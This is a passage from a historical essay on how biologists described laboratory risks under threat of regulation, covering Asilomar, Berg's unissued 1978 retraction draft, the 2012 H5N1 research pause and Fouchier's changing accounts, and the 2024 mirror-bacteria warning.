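When scientists argued over which experiments belonged at which level, they tended to find other people's work more dangerous than their own. Berg said that everyone wanted to "draw a circle around their work" and call it pure. Pollack, who had raised the alarm in 1971, admitted that he was free to worry because he didn't need the technique, and thought that if he had needed it, he would have found a reason not to worry. These remarks suggest motivated belief, although researchers also know more about their own experiments than about anyone else's.

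### Whether fear of regulation made the rules stricter

Several participants at Asilomar openly feared outside control. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, warned that one panel's detailed recommendations might end up "crystallizing into legislation". Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, worried instead about inaction. Berg later recalled him saying repeatedly that if the scientists did nothing, the public would condemn them as self-serving and the government would step in.

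Lederberg and Brenner both feared legislation but drew opposite conclusions. Lederberg's argument supports loose guidelines, because a legislature can turn a strict guideline into a strict law. Brenner's supports strict guidelines, because a legislature is less likely to act if scientists already have.

The lawyers who spoke on the third evening strengthened Brenner's case. Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that government bodies would insist on having a say. Roger Dworkin, another law professor, explained that laboratory workers or members of the public who fell ill could sue, and that the Secretary of Labor might have final authority over safety in the scientists' laboratories. Dworkin recalled that points elementary to any lawyer struck the scientists as "novel, shocking and frightening". According to Roblin, some of them became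 willing to accept modest regulation, as long as it came from NIH, which funded their research.

The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement, which they didn't want to put to a vote because they expected to lose. The next morning participants insisted on voting and approved one section after another by large majorities. Fredrickson cites counts of only four or five hands raised against the whole statement. The opponents included Lederberg, Cohen and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without such restrictions.

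Berg considered the lawyers' session the turning point, and the organisers' surprise at winning supports this. But many scientists feared being sued, which could have happened without any new law. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, was disturbed that they seemed to worry more about paying damages than about giving someone cancer.

During the meeting, Brenner also led a session on designing bacteria and viruses that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, and some participants worked late that night to sketch one. Berg said this "turned people around a lot", because researchers could now reduce the danger instead of just arguing about its size. Some participants may have voted with less conviction. Anderson voted yes because there had been no time to consider all the issues, and Boyer and Cohen later described an atmosphere in which scientists were afraid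 to speak their minds.

On balance, fear of outside control probably made the containment rules stricter. It mostly swayed people who would have preferred few rules or none, while Lederberg, who used it to argue for looser rules, was on the losing side. Boyer later said he thought the meeting was an attempt to avoid government regulation and found it "self-serving". The motive may have been self-serving, but in this case it led scientists to take more precautions rather than deny the risk.

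The same fear may have led the organisers to hide disagreement. The panel on plasmids had written a long report, and its chairman, Richard Novick, wanted it published in full. According to Grace, who draws on Krimsky's history, the organisers refused because it might look like a minority report. Krimsky connects this to Baltimore's remark that if the scientists could not agree, others would decide the issue for them.

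### What the organisers left out

The plasmid panel had also written that military use perhaps posed "the greatest potential for biohazards" from altered microorganisms, and it urged governments to ban such use by treaty. The published summary statement does not mention weapons. Nothing else in the Asilomar record comes as close to softening by omission, because a reader of the summary would not learn that a group of experts at the meeting thought military use might be the worst danger.

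Fear of regulation doesn't explain this omission very well. A treaty against biological weapons would have put little burden on a university laboratory studying frog genes. Berg said that the organisers felt they had no control over germ warfare and little useful to say about it, even though many people suspected that the Soviet Union was working on it. After the conference, Baltimore raised the concern with the government, writing to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to warn that recombinant DNA might make biological warfare worse and to ask whether the existing treaty covered it. The organisers may still have wanted to avoid alarming the public, but there is no direct evidence of this.

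They also kept the discussion away from the genetic engineering of humans. The programme did include a session on legal and ethical concerns, but Berg later described leaving out the ethics as a smart decision, and Baltimore said that scientists weren't qualified to settle such questions for everyone else. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists who wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

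These choices underlie a less flattering account of Asilomar. Krimsky argues that the organisers set aside deliberate misuse, human genetic engineering and commercial applications, and that their overriding concern was to avoid losing control of the issues. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues more broadly that the dispute in Britain and the United States was settled by social interests, notably those of national governments, rather than by solving technical problems. On this reading, biologists reduced the question of what society should do with a powerful technology to one about which laboratory the work should be done in. That made biologists the obvious people to set the rules and NIH the obvious body to enforce them.

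The organisers' defenders argue that the meeting needed a narrow agenda. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports a consensus that it succeeded only because the organisers deliberately limited it to safety. About 130 scientists had three and a half days and barely agreed on containment, so they would almost certainly not have agreed on eugenics as well.

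Both accounts can be true. The more generous one better explains 1971 to 1974, when Berg and others gave up experiments before anyone had threatened legislation. By February 1975 the organisers did want to keep control, and said so, but they did not play down the hazards they discussed. In the summary statement they wrote that "few, if any" believed the method to be free of risk. The statement gave readers a fairly honest picture of laboratory accidents but a poor one of the technology's dangers as a whole.

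NIH's new advisory committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. The pause did not stop politicians from getting involved. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a local law, but Congress never passed one. Self-regulation may not explain why. Berg thought Congress lost interest mainly because companies such as Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, showed that there was money to be made. By 1978, as part of the dispute over the bills in Congress, Berg had drafted a letter revising the 1974 warning.

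### The influenza pause of 2012

Influenza researchers declared a voluntary pause on January 20, 2012, in a letter that *Science* and *Nature* both published. Its 39 signatories included Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, who led the two teams behind the H5N1 ferret experiments. The signatories agreed to stop two kinds of work for 60 days: any research that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, and any experiments with H5N1 viruses that already could.

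The reasons they gave differed from those of 1974. Berg's group had wanted time to find out how dangerous the experiments were. Fouchier, Kawaoka and the others wanted time for governments and international organisations to discuss the research, and for scientists to explain its benefits and their precautions. They attributed the controversy to a "perceived fear" that the viruses might escape, and they assured readers that trained staff had done the work in secure laboratories with proper oversight. They accepted that researchers needed to discuss the risks in public, but they conceded mainly that people were worried.

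The timing also makes a strategic motive more plausible than in 1974. In December 2011, a month before the letter, NSABB had recommended that journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, so the signatories were already facing official restrictions. This does not show they privately thought the danger was greater than they said. Many influenza specialists sincerely believed the work was safe and would help the world prepare for a pandemic, and a pause is a sensible response to public alarm even for someone who thinks the alarm is mistaken.

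The pause, planned for 60 days, lasted just over a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 recommended extending it while experts reviewed the safety conditions, and the researchers lifted it on January 23, 2013. Even then, they said that work should not resume in countries that had not yet decided on their rules, including the United States, which paid for much of the research.

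Governments used the pause to set their own conditions for the research. Canada required the highest level of containment for the altered viruses. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review the research they funded on H5N1 and 14 other pathogens and toxins for possible misuse. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services added a special review for proposals to make H5N1 more transmissible. The voluntary pause led to funding conditions but not to a new US statute.

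In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. This pause was not voluntary, and it lasted until December 2017. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) lists it among the events that seem to show that scientists can't regulate themselves, but concludes from the early history of the NIH guidelines that self-regulation is feasible.

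### The warning about mirror bacteria

In a warning published in *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists conceded far more. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought doing so would take at least a decade and a large investment.

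They feared that immune systems, which recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. If it could find enough food that has no handedness, it might spread unchecked and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

Some of the scientists who called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria had been trying to create them or working on closely related problems. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had held a federal grant for research towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. Others included John Glass and Craig Venter, who had helped to build bacteria with synthetic genomes. The group argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless strong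 evidence emerged that the danger was not real, and that funders should refuse to support the attempt. The scientists at Asilomar, by contrast, had proposed to proceed behind better barriers.

The authors asked for restrictions on mirror bacteria when no government was threatening to regulate them, so they were not trying to head off a law. Most of them had little to lose, because nobody was close to making the organism. They also made clear that they did not want to stop research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. At least one author, Michael Kay of the University of Utah, works on such drugs. A critic like Krimsky would point out that the authors gave up a distant goal and protected work that could bring rewards sooner. But an isolated molecule can't reproduce, which is a good safety reason to restrict the bacteria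 and not the molecules.

Other researchers thought the warning went too far or came too early. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared it to banning the transistor because of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism remained very remote and that fear of it should not stop research on mirror-image molecules. Zhu's laboratory builds mirror-image versions of the machinery that cells use to copy genes and make proteins, so Zhu has an obvious stake in where limits on research are set. A mirror ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, would be useful for producing drugs and would also be a step towards a mirror cell.

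Scientists spent much of 2025 debating that line, including at a meeting in Paris in June. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, cited mirror life among other threats and complained that governments still had no coordinated plan. Neither body can impose rules on laboratories, whereas the Asilomar recommendations immediately became interim rules for federally supported laboratories in the United States.

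## Withdrawing an earlier warning while a law is pending: recombinant DNA, 1976 to 1979

By the autumn of 1977 Paul Berg wanted to take back the warning that he and ten colleagues had published in 1974. Congress was considering bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, and people who wanted restrictions still cited the warning. Berg believed that later work had shown the danger to be far smaller than the group had feared. Critics suspected that the bills had more to do with it than the evidence did. The political and scientific events came very close together:

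| Date | Politics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| June 1976 to February 1977 | Cambridge, Massachusetts, holds hearings, halts some experiments, then passes an ordinance | NIH consults specialists in gut bacteria at Bethesda (August) |
| Spring 1977 | Senator Edward Kennedy's bill goes before the Senate | Roy Curtiss tells NIH that his earlier fears were wrong (April) |
| Summer 1977 | The House considers a milder bill, and biologists petition against the legislation | Falmouth meeting (June) and Sherwood Gorbach's letter about it (July) |
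| September 1977 | Kennedy gives up his bill | Annie Chang and Stanley Cohen's experiment circulates |
| Early 1978 | House members draft a new bill | Ascot meeting (January) |
| Late 1978 to January 1979 | Congress adjourns without a law, and NIH relaxes its guidelines | Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin's polyoma experiments are under way |
| March 1979 | A senator is considering another bill | Rowe and Martin publish their first results |

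### The proposed laws

NIH released its guidelines on June 23, 1976, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The same day, the Cambridge city council opened hearings on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest level of physical containment. In recordings included in Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), Mark Ptashne, the Harvard biologist whose work was at stake, told the council that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism, and that the risk was "extraordinarily low", less than that of crossing a street. His claim about past experiments was true, but the field was three years old and nobody had the data to support his estimate of the risk. Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, defended the guidelines but told the councillors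 that she was still concerned.

The council stopped the work for six months and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and an engineer. Park and Thacher (1977) recount in *Dealing With Experts* that the board heard 75 hours of testimony and then recommended letting the research proceed under somewhat stricter rules than NIH's. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the board and later wrote a history of the dispute, commented that many claims of safety rested on analogy and "extravagant extrapolations from a narrow data base". The board asked for a national register of laboratory workers to help detect illnesses that took years to appear.

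Kennedy's bill went much further than the Cambridge ordinance. It proposed an eleven-member national commission that could license experiments and send inspectors. Six of the members had to be people who had never worked in biological research. The House bill left the rules to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, whose department included NIH. *Legislating the Laboratories*, Sullivan's July 1977 article for the *New York Times*, reported that one of the bills set fines of up to $10,000 a day and the other up to $50,000.

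Biologists quickly organised against the legislation. At two of that summer's Gordon Conferences, the series at which Singer and others had first raised the alarm in 1973, a total of 277 participants signed protests. At one of them, 140 of the 164 biologists present signed, so support there was not limited to the people who felt most strongly. But nearly all of them worked in fields the bills would have affected.

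Kennedy gave up the bill in September 1977. Early in 1978 Representatives Paul Rogers and Harley Staggers drafted another, which also failed. Fredrickson notes that NIH did not substantially relax the Asilomar restrictions until the end of 1978. By then the threat from Congress had mostly passed.

### What the new evidence covered

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had been more worried than Berg in 1974 and had urged colleagues to stop a wider range of experiments. At Asilomar, Curtiss proposed crippling *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, so that it could grow only under special conditions. He spent much of the next two years building such a strain, χ1776, and testing how well it and ordinary K-12 survived. In April 1977 Curtiss wrote to Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, that putting foreign DNA into these bacteria posed "no danger whatsoever"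 to people, except perhaps to a very careless laboratory worker. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 article opposed to regulation, Curtiss circulated many copies, and the letter helped prompt one of the Gordon Conference petitions to Congress.

Curtiss knew more than almost anyone about how K-12 behaves, which makes the change of mind credible. But the letter concerned one family of bacteria, and Curtiss had built its safest member. Later results were mixed. The designers of χ1776 had made it sensitive to bile salts, which are found in the gut, but Hunter, Ellwood and Atkinson found in *Bile salt sensitivity of Escherichia coli χ1776* (1978) that the sensitivity varied with the bacteria's condition. Researchers in Wisconsin tried several times to make the strain colonise the guts of rats and mice that had no other bacteria to compete with it, and failed.

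About 50 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to discuss the risks of K-12. Two NIH units provided money for the meeting. Several participants had fed the bacterium to human volunteers and found that it did not establish itself in the gut. Others had tried to make K-12 virulent by giving it genes from disease-causing strains, without producing a fully dangerous organism. On July 14 Sherwood Gorbach, the infectious-disease specialist from Tufts University who chaired the meeting, wrote to Fredrickson that the participants unanimously agreed that K-12 "cannot be converted into an epidemic pathogen" by inserting DNA in the laboratory.

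An epidemic pathogen spreads from person to person. A bacterium that could not do that might still make a laboratory worker ill, for instance by producing a toxin during the few days it survived in the gut. It could also pass its new DNA to a hardier bacterium before it died. Bruce Levin, a population biologist at the meeting, wrote to Fredrickson soon afterwards that participants had not agreed that such transfers were unlikely. Few legislators would have noticed the difference between a bacterium that could not cause an epidemic and one that was harmless. Gorbach's letter reached the newspapers within weeks, but the papers behind it were not published until May 1978, as *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with Escherichia coli K12*.

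Chang and Cohen, at Stanford, tested a different argument for safety. If bacteria already exchange DNA with distant species in nature, then the hybrids people feared are not really new, and many have presumably already been through natural selection. They used *E. coli* cells that made EcoRI, the enzyme Herbert Boyer had described to the Gordon Conference in 1973. They treated the cells chemically to make them take up loose DNA, and found that the enzyme cut and rejoined the pieces, including some mouse DNA, inside the living cells.

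The experiment showed that bacteria can make such hybrids without a scientist joining the pieces in a test tube. It could not show how often they do so in soil or in an intestine, because the researchers had supplied both the DNA and the treatment that let it into the cells. A hybrid that sometimes arises in nature could also still be harmful. Cohen nevertheless told Fredrickson in September 1977 that laboratory hybrids were just selected examples of a natural process. Opponents of the bills passed the unpublished manuscript around Congress that month.

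In January 1978, NIH and the European Molecular Biology Organization brought virologists together at Ascot, in England, to decide how much containment researchers needed when they put viral DNA into bacteria. The virologists did no experiments at the meeting. They reasoned that a virus has evolved elaborate ways of getting into animal cells, and that a piece of its DNA inside K-12 bacteria has lost nearly all of them, so the bacteria should usually be safer to handle than the virus itself. NIH published their report that March and used it to justify lighter rules for viral DNA. A few months later, Berg praised the new rules for reflecting a changed view of the "risk-benefit equation", which means the judgement depended partly on how useful the experiments would be.

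Rowe and Martin, both virologists at NIH, ran the most direct test of the fear that had stopped Berg's experiment in 1971. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in hamsters, into K-12. They fed the bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them, then checked the animals for signs of polyoma infection. The live bacteria did not infect the mice. Some preparations of DNA extracted from the bacteria did when injected, as did some preparations of bacterial viruses carrying two copies of the polyoma genome joined end to end. The polyoma virus itself was far more infectious than either.

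Most biologists found these results reassuring, since nobody expected an accident in which a person was injected with purified DNA. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that the infections mattered because they showed that a tumour virus could still function after passing through a bacterium. The experiments covered only one virus and one kind of bacterium, and they came too late to influence the votes of 1977 and 1978. Researchers had been planning them since 1976, but the rules that followed Asilomar required a maximum-security laboratory for such work. Fredrickson later complained that the restrictions had "paradoxically hobbled" attempts to measure the risk.

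### Berg's draft retraction

The National Library of Medicine holds an unsigned three-page statement in the name of the people who "called attention" to the hazards in 1974. Its catalogue lists it as Berg's *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)*. Nathans, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, also signed the 1974 warning. In the statement, the group calls its earlier fears "exaggerated and unwarranted" and, on the same page, opposes any special law on recombinant DNA as "undesirable and unnecessary".

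The catalogue entry has no date, but the unsigned statement can be dated from a reply that Nathans (1978) wrote to Berg on February 14. Nathans questioned a phrase about a "radical alteration" in ideas about genes, asked whether anyone had really isolated the gene for the hormone somatostatin, and suggested leaving out a reference to the public's anxiety. All three passages are in the statement. Biologists had in fact made the somatostatin gene chemically, as they reported in *Science* in December 1977, and someone has written "synthesis" by hand next to the line about the gene. Berg must therefore have written this version in the winter of 1977–78. Nathans thought the letter timely and mentioned the new bill by Rogers and Staggers in the next sentence.

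Berg had started months earlier. On September 13, 1977, he sent Nathans four versions of the statement, which drew on drafts by Cohen and by David Hogness, another signatory at Stanford (Berg 1977). Norton Zinder, who had also signed in 1974, wanted to wait, Berg wrote, "until some of the smoke has cleared". Berg disagreed but wasn't sure. He had heard that day that Kennedy was withdrawing the Senate bill. If the National Academy of Sciences now came out against legislation, he thought, Rogers might give up too, and then "our public statement would be unnecessary".

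Berg's September version, *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation* (1977), was more cautious than the one Nathans read in February. In September, Berg wrote that experts saw "little or no likelihood" that foreign DNA could make K-12 infectious. The February version stated that K-12 could not become infectious. It also omitted Berg's concession that biologists needed more experiments on how well different recombinant organisms survive and on how often species exchange genes naturally. Berg had called the original fear "premature, and probably, unwarranted" in September, and the February version dropped the word "probably".

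No major new result on K-12 explains the difference. Chang and Cohen published their experiment between the two versions, but Berg already knew of it in September. The February version doesn't mention the virologists, who had met at Ascot two weeks before Nathans replied. Most of the changes could come from editing, since Berg had told Nathans that the early drafts were ponderous and that a shorter, more positive letter would be better, and authors tend to cut qualifications first when they shorten a letter. Even so, the risk statement became more confident on much the same evidence.

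The February version also relied on "more than 250 scientific investigations" that had caused no apparent harm. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a clean record in 250 investigations is compatible with a risk of around 1 in 100 for each. If each investigation had a chance p of causing harm that someone would notice, the chance of seeing no harm in 250 of them would be (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.012. Most of the researchers were studying genes and were not looking for illness in their staff, which is why the Cambridge board had wanted a register.

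The draft would have withdrawn more than the evidence covered, because the 1974 letter from Berg and colleagues had also dealt with DNA from animal viruses. Rowe and Martin had not yet published any results in February 1978, so the signatories would have withdrawn a warning about tumour viruses a year before the first direct test of it.

They probably never issued the letter. The catalogue describes only drafts, and no signed copy or published version is known. In later letters Berg always presented the changed view as personal and never mentioned a joint retraction, which would have been the most persuasive thing to cite. Berg came closest to a formal withdrawal in comments sent to Fredrickson in September 1978 on the proposed new guidelines. Berg wrote that the group would "surely" not have called for a pause if it had known what was known in 1978, and that opponents of the research could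 no longer cite the 1974 letter as a statement of current concerns.

### Wright's argument about the consensus

Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, made the most detailed case that this reassurance was misleading. In a 1986 article, *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?*, and a 1994 book, *Molecular Politics*, Wright used meeting transcripts and private papers to trace how the claim of safety passed from the specialists who first made it to politicians.

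In 1974 biologists worried about harms including infections of laboratory staff, the transfer of dangerous genes to wild bacteria, and effects that might take years to appear. According to this argument, the specialists who met in 1976 and 1977 concentrated on whether K-12, a laboratory strain of E. coli, could start an epidemic. They had good evidence that it couldn't. Scientists and officials then told the public and Congress that experts agreed the research was safe, which was a much broader claim. Doubts about the other harms appeared only in transcripts and private letters.

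Wright also found evidence that some of the scientists had chosen to focus on epidemics with the public in mind. One participant argued, according to the transcript of the August 1976 Bethesda meeting, that epidemics were what people feared and that a convincing argument against them would remove much of the public opposition. The participant called this "molecular politics, not molecular biology", and added that a lot of science was at stake. The others may have focused on epidemics because an epidemic was the worst thing that could happen.

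Wright's later essay, which stressed the interests of governments and companies, is less relevant to Berg's draft, since the university biologists who led the 1977 campaign had their own reasons. Wright was not a neutral observer either. According to Park and Thacher, she had raised the issue on her own campus in 1976 and pressed for public control of the research. Others can still check the transcripts.

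Berg answered that scientists are supposed to change their minds. He told Fredrickson in the letter of September 1978 that there was "nothing remarkable or sinister" in it. The Asilomar report had insisted that researchers keep reviewing the rules as they learned more. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on NIH's recombinant DNA committee, defends the scientists on similar grounds in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He argues that they had no firm basis for estimating the danger when they raised the alarm, and that NIH then revised the rules as the research produced data.

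A better reply to Wright is that nearly everybody used K-12. If most recombinant DNA experiments used that strain, a finding about it covered most of the research that Congress proposed to regulate. Berg (1979) made a similar point to Fredrickson that December. The signers of the 1974 letter had imagined researchers using many strains of *E. coli*, some of which might thrive in the gut, and carriers that could move from one bacterium to another. Berg doubted that they would have raised the issue as they did had they known that almost everyone would adopt K-12 and carriers that could not spread by themselves.

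This argument works for the research of 1977 but less well for the law, which would have applied to whatever biologists did next, and they were already moving on to other organisms. In September 1978 Berg complained that NIH had taken too long to approve the use of yeast and of a soil bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, and suggested that committees of experts assess the possible risks of each. He clearly didn't think the evidence on K-12 had settled the question for other organisms. Wright is right that a legislator could not have learned this from the draft retraction, which goes straight from the claim about K-12 to a conclusion about recombinant DNA experiments in general.

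Some specialists did not accept even the claim about K-12. Richard Goldstein, a Harvard microbiologist on NIH's committee, wrote to Fredrickson on December 29, 1979, to oppose a plan to exempt most K-12 experiments from the guidelines. Stuart Levy of Tufts had found that disabled strains survived in people for longer than expected, and nobody had yet tested whether they passed DNA to the oxygen-avoiding bacteria that make up most of the gut's population. Goldstein also read the polyoma results as evidence of danger. Twelve days earlier Berg, who had the same studies available, had assured Fredrickson that "all the risk-assessment experiments" showed the system to be secure. Goldstein mentioned that Curtiss, too, had drawn NIH's attention to Levy's findings. Curtiss had helped to design the strains, so his willingness to report a result that made them look less safe counts in favour of his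 honesty.

### Were the scientists right?

The scientists were right on the main point, that *E. coli* K-12 could not easily become an epidemic pathogen. Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared in the 15 years since, and that is still true in 2026. Researchers everywhere routinely put foreign genes into K-12, and drug companies have grown hormones in engineered *E. coli* since the early 1980s. If the bacterium could easily have become an epidemic pathogen, half a century of this work would very probably have revealed it. So many experiments have now been done that the weakness of Berg's 250 investigations no longer matters.

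The record is less informative about other claims. Researchers did the early experiments under the guidelines, so the safety of those experiments doesn't show what would have happened without rules. A rare illness among laboratory workers could also have gone unnoticed in the first years, when nobody was looking for it systematically. And the later history doesn't show whether Berg was justified in writing "cannot" in February 1978.

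The scientists' forecasts about regulation were less accurate than their forecasts about bacteria. In February 1977 Berg told Fredrickson that the proposed laws were potentially more dangerous to the nation's health and welfare than the experiments, and compared them with Lysenkoism, the state-enforced doctrine that had ruined Soviet genetics. Sullivan questioned the comparison because Congress wanted to decide what was safe, not what was true. The federal bills failed, so their effects are unknown. But Cambridge did pass a law, and according to Distillations, it and Boston have since become the world's largest biotechnology centre, with more than 250 companies in Cambridge alone. Walters thinks that Asilomar and the NIH guidelines set the research back by two or three years at most.

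### Did the bills affect what they said?

Berg's letter of September 13 comes close to showing that the signatories decided to speak because of the pending bills. They had a statement ready and believed it, but Berg thought it would be unnecessary if the bills died. If they had only wanted to correct a public mistake, they would have had the same reason to publish either way. The bills also determined the timing, since Berg returned to the draft when the House took up the subject again in early 1978.

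It is harder to say whether the bills changed what Berg believed. He and Hogness opposed a law before most of the reassuring evidence came in. Hogness (1977) argued against federal legislation on January 26, 1977, and Berg attacked the proposed laws in a letter a month later, four months before Falmouth. In that letter Berg called the risks "highly conjectural", but admitted that further argument about them was futile without new data. The data, when they came, supported a position both men had already taken, and motivated belief usually arises in this situation.

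Yet Berg didn't oppose every legal control in February 1977. In the same letter to Fredrickson, he suggested a narrow law or an executive order to make companies follow the guidelines. By January 1979 he was "unalterably and unequivocally opposed" to any legislation on the research, as he told Harrison Schmitt, a Republican senator and former astronaut (Berg 1979). His position may have hardened because he had learned more and lowered his estimate of the risk, but two years of political fighting, about which he complained to Schmitt at length, would explain the change equally well.

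Berg's papers have not revealed a gap between Berg's private and public views on the size of the danger. Berg became calm about it in private first, then in public, and stayed calm after the bills of 1977 and 1978 had failed. In a July 1979 letter to a West German committee, which had no say over experiments at Stanford, Berg (1979) contrasted the early caution with a changed view. Staying calm after the bills failed is not conclusive evidence of sincerity, however, because Berg still had reasons to sound calm. Senator Adlai Stevenson III was planning another bill, and the NIH guidelines still governed Berg's own experiments.

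Other scientists' views are some evidence that Berg's change of mind was sincere. Gorbach and several of the other infectious-disease specialists at Falmouth had much less to lose from the bills than Berg did, and they too thought K-12 was harmless. Singer, one of the more cautious organisers of Asilomar, was complaining by early 1979 that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly. But Fredrickson, the official who received the reports from Falmouth and from Curtiss, was hardly impartial. In June 1977 he wrote to Joshua Lederberg about the "hurricane of political action" around them, praised a letter Lederberg had sent to a senator, and urged him to keep speaking out.

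The political mood had earlier encouraged caution. In September 1978, Berg admitted to Fredrickson that a DNA purity requirement he had drafted for the guidelines in December 1975 reflected the "supercautious mood" of the time rather than a clear scientific judgement. So some of the apparent softening after 1976 may have been the removal of caution that Berg had never thought justified.

The clearest sign that the audience mattered is how broadly Berg reassured each reader. He told Fredrickson in 1978 that he was no longer concerned about "most" recombinant DNA experiments, and in December 1979 he limited the claim to K-12 with modern carriers. In January 1979 he told Schmitt, a senator who could vote on a law, that the fears were "highly improbable and unrealistic", and did not mention K-12 or any experiments that might still need care. The letters differ partly because Fredrickson had asked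 for comments on technical rules and Schmitt had asked about a bill. But the bill would have covered all the organisms that Berg left out, and a senator would have needed the qualification more than the director of NIH did.

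## Redescribing an experiment when publication or funding is at stake: gain-of-function virology

Berg and his colleagues argued about laws that would have covered a whole field. Virologists who alter dangerous pathogens have more often had to persuade a committee or funder about a single experiment, when a journal was about to publish the paper or an official was deciding whether to release the next year's funding.

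### Two accounts of the ferret experiment

Ron Fouchier first described his altered H5N1 bird flu in public on September 12, 2011, at an influenza conference in Malta. The virus could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers most often use to stand in for people. For the next five months, news reports based on his talks and interviews said the virus spread as easily as seasonal flu and killed the animals that caught it. On February 29, 2012, Fouchier told a panel in Washington that it did neither.

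*Science versus Spin* (Sandman, 2012) puts his statements in order. Peter Sandman is a consultant who had worked with government agencies on influenza communication for more than a decade. Two news reports, Cohen's *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (2012) and CIDRAP's *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012), give further details of the Washington panel.

| Date and occasion | Spread between ferrets | Ferrets infected through the air | Fatality rate in people |
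|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2011, Malta conference | "as efficiently transmitted as the seasonal virus" | Killed, according to *New Scientist*'s account of the talk | No figure reported |
| November 28, 2011, Erasmus press release | Easy and rapid | Not mentioned | 60% of the 600 people infected so far |
| January 20, 2012, ABC News visit to the laboratory | No new statement | All 40 ferrets died, according to ABC | No figure reported |
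| February 29, 2012, Washington panel | "If anything", the virus "spreads poorly" | Some fell ill, none died | Lower than 60%, because mild cases go undetected |
| March 26, 2012, podcast interview | No new statement | "they only get sick" | No figure reported |
| April 3–4, 2012, Royal Society meeting in London | No new statement | No new statement | "No doubt" that it is not 60% |

The largest change concerned lethality. In Washington, Fouchier said that ferrets had died only after receiving very high doses directly, and that none of the seven infected through the air became severely ill. With only seven animals, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no deaths even if the virus killed a third of the ferrets that caught it through the air.

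Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan and a member of NSABB, had read the unpublished paper. "What Ron is saying now is not what was in the paper," he told *Science*'s news site. Imperiale said the board had understood from the paper that the virus was also lethal when it spread through the air. Fouchier replied in the March podcast that many quotations in the press were "simply wrong", and that his manuscript and his Malta talk had both described ferrets that fell ill and survived. Outsiders can't check either account, because no recording of the talk exists and the first version of the manuscript is not public.

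Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded the experiment, told Cohen that the revised account was "overwhelmingly less about new data" than about understanding the old data clearly. So either several careful listeners had misunderstood Fouchier, or he had changed how he described results he already had.

Fouchier's complaint about the press is weak on spread, because two publications quoted him directly after Malta, in nearly the same words, and his own institution repeated the claim in November. Erasmus also said on its website that bird flu "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought", which nobody had tested. Jody Lanard, Sandman's wife and colleague, wrote to Erasmus and to Fouchier in January to ask for a correction. She got no answer, and Erasmus didn't change the sentence until around June. His complaint is stronger on lethality, since *New Scientist* and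 ABC paraphrased him and there is no direct quotation of him saying that ferrets died after catching the virus through the air, but he let those reports stand for months.

Fouchier's early account of the experiment was the exaggerated one. When *Science* published the paper in June 2012, Fouchier and his co-authors reported in the abstract that no ferret infected through the air had died. Sandman thinks Fouchier wanted to arouse interest in the autumn and to calm people down by February, when alarm threatened to keep the paper out of print, though he admits that he is inferring the motives. If Sandman is right, the threat of restriction led Fouchier to correct an exaggeration in February rather than to soften an accurate statement of the risk.

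His February remarks about people are harder to defend. He told the panel that almost everyone has had seasonal flu and would probably have some protection against a virus like H5N1, so few would become severely ill. He based this on an earlier ferret experiment. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on NSABB, answered that no other data supported the claim and that many real cases were evidence against it. The patients who had died of H5N1 had presumably caught seasonal flu before.

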